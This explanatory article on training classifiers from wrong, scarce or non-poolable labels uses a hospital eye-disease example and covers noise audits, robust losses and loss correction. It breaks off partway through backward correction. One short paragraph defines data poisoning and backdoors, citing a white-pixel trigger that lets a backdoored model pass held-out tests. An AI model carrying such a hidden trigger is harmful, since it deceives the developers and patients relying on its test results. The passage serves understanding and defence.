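# Learning from imperfect data: wrong labels, scarce labels and data that cannot be pooled, and what they mean for safety

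## Three ways training data falls short

Machine learning programs learn a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of machine learning depends on people labeling examples with the right answer, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia or an email is spam. Textbook methods assume that these labels are correct, plentiful and all in one place. Real data often violates one of these assumptions, and sometimes all three. Researchers study what a model can still learn from such imperfect data and how to detect when it has learned the wrong thing. Detection is a safety problem because developers often test a model on data from the same flawed source as its training data.

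### Learning from labelled examples

Suppose three hospitals want a program that detects a certain disease in photographs of the back of the eye. Together they hold 60,000 photographs, 5% of which show the disease. Doctors have labelled only 2,000 of the photographs "diseased" or "healthy", and one in ten of those labels, at random, is wrong. Privacy rules require each hospital to keep its photographs on its own computers.

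A photograph together with its label is a labelled example. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, here two. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The network outputs a probability of disease, and the user picks the threshold above which the verdict is "diseased". Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, describes learning as using data to choose from an initial set of candidate prediction rules. For a network, the candidates are all the possible settings of its parameters.

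To choose, the computer needs a penalty for bad predictions, which is the job of a loss function. For two classes the usual choice is cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log g + (1 − y) log(1 − g)]

Here y is 1 if the label is "diseased" and 0 if it is "healthy", and g is the probability of disease that the network predicts. Training means minimising the average loss over the training examples (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025, in *Machine Learning*). The computer works out which small change to each parameter would lower the average, makes those changes, and repeats.

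The formula also shows how a wrong label harms training. If the network gives a diseased eye a 0.9 probability of disease, the loss is about 0.11 when the label is correct and 2.30 when someone has labelled the eye "healthy" by mistake. The loss from the wrong label is about twenty times as large, and the mislabelled example changes the parameters more than a similar example with a correct label does.

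A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones. Seldin compares relying on it to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If enough poor archers shoot, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck. The risk is especially high with neural networks, since they can fit individual training labels, including wrong ones, without learning a rule that generalises (memorisation). So developers hold back some labelled examples as a test set and measure the finished model on those. Duarte and colleagues add that nobody should use the test set to make decisions about the model, such as when to stop training. Those decisions require a separate held-out set, called the validation set.

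### Wrong, scarce and scattered

Label noise means wrong labels in a dataset, and the noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates from 8.0% to 38.5% for real datasets. The highest is for Clothing1M, a collection of about a million pictures from shopping websites. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) reports that its makers took each label from a keyword in the text around the picture. The lowest is for a set of animal photographs that trained students sorted by hand, with deliberately confusing pairs such as cat and lynx. Researchers use these datasets because they are noisy, so the range is a poor guide to the noise rate of a typical dataset.

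Labels on eye photographs are sometimes wrong too. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,100 photographs from community screening for diabetic eye disease. Community health workers graded the images first, and experts then agreed on a reference grade for each, so the first grades are a natural sample of label noise.

Cost makes labels scarce as well as unreliable. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, describe the usual compromise in medical imaging: software extracts a large number of unreliable labels from patient records, and a panel of radiologists checks a small subset. The hospitals in the example also have 58,000 photographs with no label. Semi-supervised learning tries to use them by training on a few labelled and many unlabelled examples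 together.

Another response is to start from a foundation model already trained on images. A foundation model is trained on broad data and later adapted to a task by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task itself. According to the glossary of the US standards institute NIST (2025), the broad training relies on self-supervised learning, in which the answers come from the data themselves, for instance when a model has to fill in a missing part. Fine-tuning can reduce the number of labels a hospital needs, but those labels must still be correct because they define what counts as disease.

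Training data can also be split among holders who are not allowed to pool it. A briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor and Spain's data protection agency (European Union, 2025) gives the example of brain tumours, where no single location held enough data to train a system. Federated learning addresses this by moving the model instead of the data. A server sends a model to every data holder, or client, which may be a hospital or a phone. Each client trains the model on its own examples and returns only the changed parameters. The server combines these using an aggregation rule, most simply a weighted average (federated averaging), and sends the result out for another round.

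The drawback is that nobody sees all the data. According to the briefing, developers cannot compare one source against another or check the quality of the whole, and may struggle to judge whether a source is credible. Clients' data also tend to differ in distribution. Researchers call such data heterogeneous, or non-IID, and the differences affect how a prediction should be interpreted. Suppose a pattern of blood vessels is 19 times as common in diseased eyes as in healthy ones. Where 5% of patients have the disease, an eye with that pattern has a 50% chance of being diseased. At a specialist clinic where 20% have it, the chance is 83%. More generally, Duarte and colleagues note that a classifier's probabilities reflect the class frequencies in its training data and are misleading where the frequencies differ.

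### Which labels are wrong

The most important fact about label errors is which examples they affect, and a noise rate leaves that out. In the invented example the noise is random, so every label has the same chance of flipping, whatever the image shows. In class-dependent noise the chance varies with the true class. Zhu and colleagues give the example of annotators who label wolves as huskies at a roughly constant rate, whatever the background or angle of the picture. In instance-dependent noise the chance also varies with the individual example, as when a blurry X-ray is more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one.

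A transition matrix describes random and class-dependent noise completely. It is a table that gives, for each true class, the probability of each recorded label. For the eye photographs it looks like this:

| | Recorded "healthy" | Recorded "diseased" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly healthy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Truly diseased | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each row adds up to 1. (Some papers swap rows and columns, among them *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), so it pays to check.) In general the two error rates need not match. Write ρ₊ for the share of diseased eyes that doctors record as healthy, and ρ₋ for the share of healthy eyes that they record as diseased. If an image has a true probability η of showing disease, then Zhu and colleagues derive the probability that its label reads "diseased":

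η_noisy = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) η + ρ₋

They require ρ₊ + ρ₋ to stay below 1. If the sum equals 1, the first term is zero and the label carries no information about the image.

When both rates are 0.1, the formula becomes 0.8η + 0.1, and an image at exactly 50% stays at 50%. A classifier that learned the noisy probabilities perfectly would therefore still put the boundary between the classes in the right place, but learning them that well would take far more than 2,000 labels.

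Class-dependent noise shifts the decision threshold. Suppose instead that doctors miss 30% of diseased eyes and wrongly flag only 2% of healthy ones. The probability that an image is labelled "diseased" is then 0.68η + 0.02, which exceeds one half only when the true probability of disease is above about 71%. A model that learned from these labels would classify many probably diseased eyes as healthy, even though the overall noise rate is 3.4%, about a third of what it was before.

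Instance-dependent noise would need a separate matrix for every image. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) shows the difference by corrupting the same dataset ten times. Class-dependent noise spread errors evenly within each class, whereas instance-dependent noise repeatedly mislabelled the same examples, mostly ones the trained model was also uncertain about. In a clinic, this would mean a second reader may well repeat the first reader's mistake.

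Ma and colleagues measured how much the pattern of label errors matters on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes. They flipped labels at a rate of 50% and trained a standard network. Its best accuracy during training was 93.8% when the errors were spread evenly over the classes and 76.6% when they depended on the image. The likely reason is that an even spread gives each of the eight wrong classes only about 6% of the labels, far less than the true class keeps, while image-dependent errors concentrate on the most plausible wrong class. The image-dependent errors were synthetic, made from another network's second guesses, and human mistakes may follow a different pattern.

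Much of the theory still assumes class-dependent noise. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix* defends this assumption by arguing that it has worked in practice, even where noise may vary between examples.

### When most positive labels are wrong

In the eye photograph example, if one label in ten is wrong purely at random, a "diseased" label is right only about one time in three.

The reason is that healthy eyes are so much more common. Diseased eyes with a correct label make up 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 of the total. Healthy eyes with a flipped label make up 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. Together that is 0.14, so 14% of images carry the label "diseased", nearly three times the true share, and only 0.045/0.14 = 32% of those images show the disease. In the 2,000 labelled photographs, the expected counts are:

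| | Recorded "healthy" | Recorded "diseased" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly healthy | 1,710 | 190 | 1,900 |
| Truly diseased | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 1,720 | 280 | 2,000 |

The "healthy" labels, by contrast, are almost all correct, with 10 errors in 1,720 (0.6%). An expert who re-read only the 280 positives would therefore catch 190 of the 200 errors. The remaining ten would be the dangerous ones, because they are diseased eyes recorded as healthy.

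Rarity similarly distorts the scoring of models, because average accuracy can rank a useless program above a useful one. If 100 of 2,000 photographs show diseased eyes, a program that answers "healthy" every time is right 95% of the time but finds nobody who is ill. A model that detects 80 of the diseased eyes and correctly clears 95% of the healthy ones gets 80 + 1,805 = 1,885 right, which is 94.25%.

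Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even though a false alarm leads to a second appointment, while a patient whose disease is missed may lose their sight. Evaluators therefore also report the true positive rate (the share of diseased eyes that the model flags, 80% here) and the false positive rate (the share of healthy eyes that it flags, 5%). Accuracy can also hide failures on any small group. If a model failed on every patient with a condition affecting one person in a hundred, its average accuracy could fall by at most one percentage point.

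### How the shortfalls meet

Trying to make a small set of labels go further introduces wrong labels. A common way to use unlabelled images is to have a partly trained model label them and then train on these pseudo-labels. *Pseudo-Label Noise Suppression Techniques for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2022) calls them "inevitably error-prone" and adds that some researchers call them noisy labels. Research on scarce labels and research on wrong labels also share tools. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) finds mechanisms for tolerating noise in every category of pseudo-labelling method it covers.

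Pseudo-label errors are likely to be instance-dependent, because a model repeatedly mislabels particular kinds of image. Training on these wrong labels can make the model more confident in its errors, which researchers call confirmation bias. Some methods, such as FixMatch, keep only the pseudo-labels that the model assigns with high confidence. This works to the extent that the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

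Federated clients often have wrong labels too, because each site labels its own data and nobody outside can check. In *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give each client its own transition matrix and work out how this affects the probability that a label is right. For example, with 100 classes and 40% of labels wrong at every site, a model that never trained on an image's recorded label might give that label a 5% chance of being right. If the client's mistakes are spread over all the other classes, the probability that the label is right is still about 0.89, because few of those mistakes would land on this particular class. But the probability is only about 0.07 if the client often confuses this class with the classes the model rates as more likely.

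Combining the clients' error statistics does not recover such habits. In one simulated federation of 20 clients and ten classes, nine clients each gave all their mislabelled examples of a given class the same wrong label. Across the whole federation, the most common wrong label accounted for only 33% of the errors on average. Peng and colleagues' calculation assumes that noise within a client depends only on the class, which would not hold for a hospital with one bad camera.

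Scarce labels also make it hard for each hospital to estimate its own error rates. If the three hospitals in the example split the 2,000 labels equally, each has about 93 photographs labelled "diseased", of which only about 30 show the disease.

Unlike the accidental errors above, poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data or of the updates that clients send to the server. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. In NIST's example, a square of white pixels makes an image model return the label an attacker wants. Ordinary test photographs don't contain this square, so a model with a backdoor can still do well on a held-out test.

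## Finding out how many labels are wrong

The eye example assumes a noise rate of 10%. A real hospital would have to measure its own rate, and would also want to know which labels are wrong. The simplest way to measure the rate is to check a random sample. If a perfect expert re-reads 200 of the 2,000 labelled photographs and finds 20 wrong labels, the estimate is 10%, give or take about four percentage points. But this doesn't identify the other wrong labels, of which there are about 180 among the remaining 1,800 photographs.

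### Reading every photograph twice

No expert is always right, so the usual check is to compare labels from different experts. Suppose two doctors independently read all 2,000 photographs and each is wrong 10% of the time. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, or 360 photographs, and a third reader can settle those. Both doctors are wrong in another 1% of cases, or 20 photographs. With only two possible answers, they agree on the wrong one, so nobody checks those photographs again.

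An auditor can also run this calculation backwards. If the doctors disagree on a share d of the photographs, and their errors are independent and equally common, each doctor's error rate is

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

which gives 10% when d is 18%. The weak point is independence. Whatever the pattern of errors, d = 2(e − s), where s is the share of photographs that both doctors get wrong, and the auditor can observe only d. Suppose 5% of the photographs are so blurry that both doctors always misread them, and the doctors make their other errors independently. Each is still wrong 10% of the time, but they now disagree on only about 9.5% of photographs, and the formula returns an error rate of 5%.

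Errors shared by several labellers are common enough to measure. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Three workers labelled each image, and the original labels served as the truth. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, is now a common source of real human errors. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote was wrong about 9% of the time. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images but were all correct on only 59.79%, so they separately chose the same wrong answer on about 240 images. If their errors had been independent and evenly spread over the wrong classes, this would have happened on about three images.

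Specialists share errors too. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs for diabetic eye disease. They first worked alone, then discussed every photograph on which they differed until they agreed, a procedure called adjudication. Judged by the agreed grades, each specialist working alone had correctly cleared 99% of the eyes without moderate or worse disease, but had caught only 74% to 82% of the eyes with it. A majority vote of the three caught 88%. The true figure for the majority vote may be lower, because the specialists never discussed photographs that all three had misread in the same way. If only 5% of eyes are diseased, a reader who misses a fifth of the diseased eyes can still have an overall error rate of about 2%.

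One common source of disagreement was dust or marks on the lens that looked like tiny bulges in the blood vessels. A dirty camera repeats the same mark in many pictures, so a reader who mistakes it for a bulge once will probably do so again. Adjudication corrected many of these errors, but it is slow. To develop their model, Krause and colleagues adjudicated 3,737 photographs and trained on 1.6 million others without adjudication. At that scale, software has to pick out the labels to recheck.

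### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to estimate how many labels are wrong with only one label per example and no expert. The auditor splits the labelled examples into four parts, trains a model on three of them and uses it to predict the labels in the fourth. The auditor repeats this with each part held out in turn, so every example gets predicted probabilities from a model that never trained on its label.

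Next, the auditor sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the models give to that class among examples carrying its label. For the eye photographs, models that had learned the noisy probabilities perfectly would produce thresholds of 0.36 for "diseased" and 0.895 for "healthy". The "diseased" threshold is low because two thirds of the eyes labelled "diseased" are healthy. An eye with a 0.45 probability of a "diseased" label therefore counts as probably diseased, even though "healthy" is the more likely label. Without separate thresholds, the auditor would seldom count an example as belonging to a rare class.

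The auditor then builds a table of counts. Each example goes in the row of its recorded label and the column of the class whose threshold it reaches. If it reaches several thresholds, the class with the highest probability wins, and if it reaches none, the auditor leaves it out. With invented counts, the table for the hospitals might look like this:

| | Probably healthy | Probably diseased | Left out |
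|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded "healthy" | 1,490 | 10 | 220 |
| Recorded "diseased" | 140 | 60 | 80 |

The auditor scales each row up to its full size to allow for the examples left out. Of the 200 counted photographs recorded as "diseased", 70% look healthy, so the auditor estimates that 196 of all 280 are mislabelled. Scaling the "healthy" row in the same way raises its 10 suspicious labels to about 11. The estimated total is 207 wrong labels out of 2,000, or 10.4%. The auditor then ranks the suspicious examples by how far the probability of the recorded label falls below that of the most probable alternative.

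Northcutt and colleagues prove that the table picks out all the wrong labels and no others if three conditions hold. The noise must be class-dependent. Images of a class must receive that class's label more often than images of any other class do. Errors in the predicted probabilities must be too small to put any of them on the wrong side of a threshold. A model trained on 2,000 photographs with about 90 correct "diseased" labels could easily make larger errors than that.

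In practice, the method finds most wrong labels but also flags many correct ones. When Northcutt and colleagues corrupted 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, it found 86% to 88% of the wrong ones, but about a third of the labels it flagged were correct. They also applied a variant to ImageNet, a large set of web photographs in 1,000 classes, and had people check 500 of the flagged images, 58% of which had a real problem. Sometimes the problem was in the list of classes, which includes "maillot" twice and has separate entries for "tub" and "bathtub".

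### Auditing a network that has fitted its errors

Confident learning needs extra models because a fully trained network can't reliably detect errors in its own training labels. Early in training, a photograph of a diseased eye labelled "healthy" stands out because its loss is high (2.30 in the earlier example). Networks usually fit wrong labels later than correct ones, but they do fit them with enough training. Once the network gives "healthy" a probability of 99%, the loss is 0.01 and no longer distinguishes the photograph from correctly labelled ones.

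*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network's disagreement with the recorded labels, which can reveal how many are wrong, almost disappears with longer training. The paper used the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, which include a wrong label for an image if any of its three workers gave one. After two passes through the data, the network's prediction differed from the recorded label on 39.5% of the audited images, close to the true noise rate of 39.4%. After 40 passes, it differed on 0.6%.

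One remedy is to save copies of the network during training. In *Loss Knows Best*, Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026) average an example's loss over all the saved copies of a network trained on other data. They planted wrong labels in videos of gallbladder surgery, and this average separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.92. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But a hospital that buys a finished model may not receive the earlier copies this method needs.

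Li and colleagues' audit works on the finished network alone. It uses the gradient, which records for each parameter how much a small change would raise or lower the loss on one example. They show that

gradient of the loss = −(1 − p) × gradient of the label's lead

where p is the probability the network gives to the recorded label, and the lead is that label's score minus a weighted average of the other classes' scores, with the weights held fixed. As the network fits the label, p approaches 1 and the whole gradient shrinks towards zero. That is why scores based on its size fail along with the loss. But the factor 1 − p is the same for every parameter. If the auditor takes absolute values and divides by their sum, it cancels. What remains, the gradient allocation, describes which parameters the example would change most, regardless of how much.

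The auditor averages the allocations of all examples with the same recorded label to get a profile for each class. A cat labelled "dog" matches neither profile well, because the image has a cat's features and the label produces a dog's pattern of errors. For each example, the auditor finds the other class whose profile the allocation most resembles, recomputes the allocation with that class as the label, and checks which of the two labels fits better. Fit is the allocation's similarity to its label's class profile minus its highest similarity to any other class profile. If the new label fits better, the auditor flags the example. This label-swap rule has no threshold to tune.

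Li and colleagues tested the rule on networks that had fitted 99% to 100% of their wrong labels. On the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, it reached AUCs of 0.954 and 0.965 with their two main networks. The loss, the size of the gradient and a related score called self-influence reached only 0.73 to 0.76. The best older score that needs only the finished network, which compares an image's internal features with those of each class, reached 0.79 to 0.84. Across all the noisy image labels they tested with these two networks, the rule's AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.995.

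The eye hospitals should be careful with these figures because their task has only two classes. The lead of "diseased" over "healthy" is the negative of the lead of "healthy" over "diseased", so taking absolute values makes them identical. Swapping a photograph's label therefore doesn't change the allocation, and the auditor is only checking which class profile the photograph resembles more. All the image sets in the study have at least ten classes, and the only two-class tasks are in text, where the AUC was about 0.65 to 0.71.

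The hospitals would benefit because the photographs can stay on site. Each hospital would compute the allocations itself and send the auditor eight numbers per photograph, plus two per class. About 50 examples per class were enough in Li and colleagues' tests, and each hospital has about 93 photographs labelled "diseased".

### From flagged labels to a noise rate

It is tempting to take the share of flagged labels, which Li and colleagues call the reading, as the noise rate. The two are related by an identity:

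reading = true noise rate × recall / precision

Recall is the share of wrong labels that the audit flags, and precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong, an audit with recall of 0.70 and precision of 0.94 would flag 10% × 0.70 / 0.94 = 7.4% of all labels. Among the hospitals' 2,000 labels, it would flag about 149, of which 140 are wrong and nine are right, and it would miss the other 60 errors.

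An audit can give a correct reading and still be bad at identifying which labels are wrong. If recall and precision were both 0.5, the reading would be exactly 10%, but half the flagged labels would be correct and half the wrong labels would be missed. When precision is higher than recall, the reading is a lower bound on the noise rate. This was usually the case for fitted networks in Li and colleagues' experiments, but on photographs of 1,000 species with 40% of labels changed at random, the reading was 42.5%.

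They also compared the label-swap audit with confident learning on the same images. These are averages over 11 sets of noisy labels, except for the first two rows and the last:

| | Confident learning | Label-swap audit |
|---|---|---|
| Extra models to train | 4 | 0 |
| Time on CIFAR | about 23 minutes | 14 seconds |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.958 |
| Precision | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Reading as a share of the true rate | 93% | 74% |
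| Correct CIFAR-100 labels flagged | 4.6% | 1.0% |

The difference in AUC is not statistically significant. Confident learning comes closer to the true number of errors, partly because it finds more of them and partly because its false alarms offset some of the errors it misses. For a hospital that trains its own models, the better estimate is well worth 23 minutes. The label-swap audit makes more sense when a hospital can't retrain the model or when each false alarm takes up an expert's time.

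A low reading is weak evidence that labels are clean, especially for text. Li and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model, to sort news articles using labels of which 37% were wrong. When they audited the trained model, the average reading was below 1%.

The hospitals could estimate recall themselves by flipping some expert-checked labels at random, retraining, and counting how many of the flips the audit finds. But random flips are easier to find than human mistakes. On CIFAR-10, one of the networks estimated a label error rate of 19.4% when random errors affected 20.3% of labels, but only 11.8% when human errors affected 16.5%.

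### The errors that audits miss

Human mistakes are harder to find because people confuse things that look alike. The workers who labelled CIFAR-10N mostly confused trucks with automobiles and animals with other animals. Wei and colleagues also collected labels for CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes. The most common label for images of pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong, so asking more workers with similar knowledge might only make the wrong answer look more certain.

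On those CIFAR-100 labels, the label-swap audit found 54% of the errors that confused classes from unrelated groups, but only 28% of those that confused classes within a group, such as two kinds of tree. On the 1,000 species, it found 97% of the labels that had been changed to a random species and 49% of those changed to a related one. For the hospitals, this suggests that an audit would find a clearly diseased eye labeled "healthy" through a clerical error more easily than an early case that the doctor misread. The misread early cases may matter more, because a model that learns from them will miss early disease in new patients.

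Wrong labels are also harder to find on ambiguous images. CIFAR-10H records how much people disagree about the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, using labels from about 51 people per image. Li and colleagues drew one person's label per image at random, trained a model on those labels and audited them. Of the wrong labels, 62% were on images where fewer than 90% of people had chosen the true class. The audit found 11% to 18% of those errors, depending on the image group, and 39% of the rest.

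Confident learning doesn't solve this either. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors the method reports on CIFAR-10 did not match the images that people find uncertain. Asking several people is still the only good way to learn which images are ambiguous.

### When disagreement is not a mistake

Some examples may have no single true answer, even though we have so far defined wrong labels by assuming there is one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates annotation errors, such as carelessness or misread instructions, from disagreement that reflects real ambiguity or differences in judgement. It cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbot answers. People disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

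Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical test for whether annotators disagree because some items are hard or because they interpret the task differently. The test uses data in which annotators judge whether they accept each other's labels. If acceptance depends mainly on the item, some items are hard, and it is reasonable to assume a shared truth. If it depends on who labelled and who judged, and the same pairs of people keep accepting each other's answers, the annotators probably interpret the task differently.

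Chew and colleagues studied 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first. The odds that a label would differ from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for others. That figure is partly circular, because they identified ambiguous pairs from the annotations themselves. A more informative result came from counting as errors only the labels that annotators themselves later rejected. The variation in these errors came from the annotators, some of whom were much less consistent than others, and almost none came from the items.

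Better definitions can remove some disagreement. The specialists in Krause and colleagues' study found the official grading scale ambiguous in places, such as the boundary between moderate and severe disease, and they resolved many of their disputes once they had agreed on more precise rules.

For disagreement that survives discussion, a soft label keeps the information that a majority vote throws away. If three of five doctors call an eye diseased, its label becomes 0.6 instead of 1. The cross-entropy formula accepts this without any change:

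loss = −[0.6 log g + 0.4 log(1 − g)]

The loss is lowest when the network's predicted probability g is 0.6, whereas a label of 1 would push the network towards certainty. But a soft label based on five readers is only a rough estimate. If 60% of all doctors would call the eye diseased, panels of five would typically be off by about 20 percentage points. Soft labels also include careless mistakes. If every doctor makes such a mistake 10% of the time, even an obviously diseased eye gets a label of about 0.9, and the network learns to be unsure where careful doctors are sure. So it is better to correct the careless mistakes first and use soft labels only for the cases that remain disputed.

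### Relabelling, removing or keeping

Removing the flagged examples is the easiest response and often works well. Li and colleagues retrained their networks without them, and test accuracy rose for all 22 combinations of network and noisy labels, by an average of 11.5 percentage points. On the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, one network's accuracy rose from 72.1% to 89.1%. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction, so the gain did not come from having a smaller training set. Removing the labels that confident learning flagged worked equally well.

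Removing flagged images is riskier when a class is rare. Alwis and colleagues warn that a suspicious score can also come from an ambiguous image or a rare but genuine case. Suppose the nine correctly labelled images among the hospitals' 149 flagged ones all showed unusual-looking diseased eyes. Deleting them would remove a tenth of the 90 correctly labelled diseased eyes, and probably the ones most useful for training the model.

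Automatic relabelling keeps the images but can introduce new errors. In Li and colleagues' image experiments, the audit proposed the true class for a median of 73% of wrong labels, and for as few as 39%. With two classes, flipping a wrong label always corrects it. If the hospitals flipped all 149 flagged labels, they would correct 140 errors and create nine, leaving 69 wrong labels. If an expert reviewed the flags instead and made no mistakes, 60 would remain.

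For this dataset, though, it is better to re-read all 280 photographs labelled "diseased" before any audit, since by the earlier counts this would catch 190 of the 200 errors. The audit is more useful for the 1,720 labelled "healthy", which include about ten diseased eyes and would take six times as long to re-read in full. There the expert can start with the most suspicious photographs and continue for as long as the budget allows. Nogueira, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking in Remote Sensing*, recommend ranking for a related reason. They work with building outlines on satellite images, where a label can be partly right, so a yes-or-no flag would discard useful information.

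Some flagged photographs should stay in the dataset. If the expert confirms that an odd-looking eye is diseased, its label is correct and the model needs the example. If several experts still disagree after discussing a photograph, the hospitals can keep it with a soft label.

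## Training on labels that are partly wrong

Any audit misses some wrong labels, so a hospital also needs a training method that limits the harm they do. The methods differ mainly in how much they assume about the errors. The worked examples below use the hospitals' original 2,000 labels, with one in ten flipped at random.

### Memorisation

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained ordinary networks on the result. One network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes gives. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95% of about a million random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of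 random labels.

Regularisation techniques, which discourage overly complex solutions, did not reliably prevent this. Even with them, the ImageNet network fitted about 90% of the random labels. Why the same networks generalise well from correct labels remains a puzzle, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) revisits. In the hospitals' case, a network could reach 100% training accuracy by learning all 200 wrong labels.

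Fortunately, a network would probably learn the wrong labels late in training. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest. The networks first learned patterns shared by many examples, and random labels don't follow such patterns.

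In another experiment, Arpit and colleagues trained 100 networks from different starting points for a single pass through the data. With true labels, many images were classified correctly by nearly every network, and others by almost none. So some correctly labelled images are hard, and a network learns them late, as it does mislabelled ones. Most of the methods below have trouble distinguishing hard examples from mislabelled ones.

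### Stopping early

The cheapest response is to stop training when validation accuracy peaks. The validation labels are noisy too, but random noise does little harm here. If a model's true accuracy is a, its expected accuracy against the hospitals' labels is

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

which rises and falls with a. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. The relation can break down when errors depend on the class or the image.

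Accuracy is still the wrong measure when disease is rare. The program that always answers "healthy" scores 86% against the noisy labels, while the useful model from the first section, which detects 80% of diseased eyes and clears 95% of healthy ones, scores 85.4%. A better measure is how often each flags eyes in the two labelled groups. The useful model flags about 29% of the eyes labelled "diseased" and 5% of those labelled "healthy", while the program that always answers "healthy" flags none in either group.

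Early stopping combines well with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Arpit and colleagues compared regularisation techniques and found that dropout was the most effective at slowing memorisation without reducing accuracy on real data. Neither early stopping nor dropout needs an estimate of the label noise, which is a good reason to try them first.

### Losses that tolerate noise

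Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a confident network pays a very large penalty on a wrong label. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, identified losses that avoid this. They call a loss L symmetric if, for any prediction f(x), its values over all k possible labels add up to the same constant:

L(f(x), 1) + L(f(x), 2) + … + L(f(x), k) = C

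Suppose a share r of the labels is wrong and the errors fall evenly on the other classes. Let R be the average loss a model would have with correct labels. Its average loss with the noisy ones is then

(1 − r)R + r(C − R)/(k − 1) = rC/(k − 1) + [1 − rk/(k − 1)]R

The first term is the same for every model. If r is below (k − 1)/k, the factor in front of R is positive, so the model with the lowest noisy loss also has the lowest clean loss. This limit on r is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. At the hospitals' noise rate, the noisy loss is 0.1C + 0.8R.

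Absolute error meets the condition. If the network gives probability p to the recorded label, the loss is 2 − 2p, and with two classes the losses for the two labels always add up to 2. Cross-entropy does not meet it, because its two losses add up to 2.41 when the network gives one label a probability of 0.9, and to 4.62 when it gives one label 0.99.

On MNIST with 60% of labels wrong, Ghosh and colleagues measured 98.0% accuracy when training with absolute error and 58.9% with cross-entropy. Their closest case to the hospitals' is a two-class set of film reviews, where absolute error reached 85.0% and cross-entropy 77.3% with 15% of labels wrong. But on a large set of news articles with no added noise, absolute error was about four points less accurate than cross-entropy.

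A network trained with absolute error learns slowly from examples whose recorded label it gives a low probability. If that probability is p, the gradient on the label's score has size 1 − p under cross-entropy and 2p(1 − p) under absolute error. When p is 0.01, these are 0.99 and about 0.02. The small gradient protects the network from wrong labels, but it also slows learning from an unusual diseased eye with a correct label. Generalised cross-entropy is a compromise between the two losses. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general recipe for making other losses symmetric.

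The guarantee is also weaker for class-dependent noise. It holds only if examples from each class get the correct label more often than any other single label, and if the best possible classifier has zero loss. No classifier can reach zero loss on eyes that are truly ambiguous.

### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

A hospital that knows its transition matrix T can use it directly. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe two ways. For the hospitals,

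T = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]]

with "healthy" first and "diseased" second.

Forward correction changes the network's prediction before computing the loss. Suppose 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, and the network gives an eye a 0.2 probability of being healthy and 0.8 of being diseased. The probability that its *label* is "healthy" is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the corrected prediction is (0.26, 0.74). Training compares this with the recorded label. Neither corrected probability can go below 0.1, so the loss on a wrong label can't exceed about 2.30, however confident the network is. After training, the hospital drops the correction and uses the network's own output.

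Backward correction changes the loss instead, using the inverse of the matrix:

T⁻¹ = [[1.125, −0.125], [−0.125, 1.125]]

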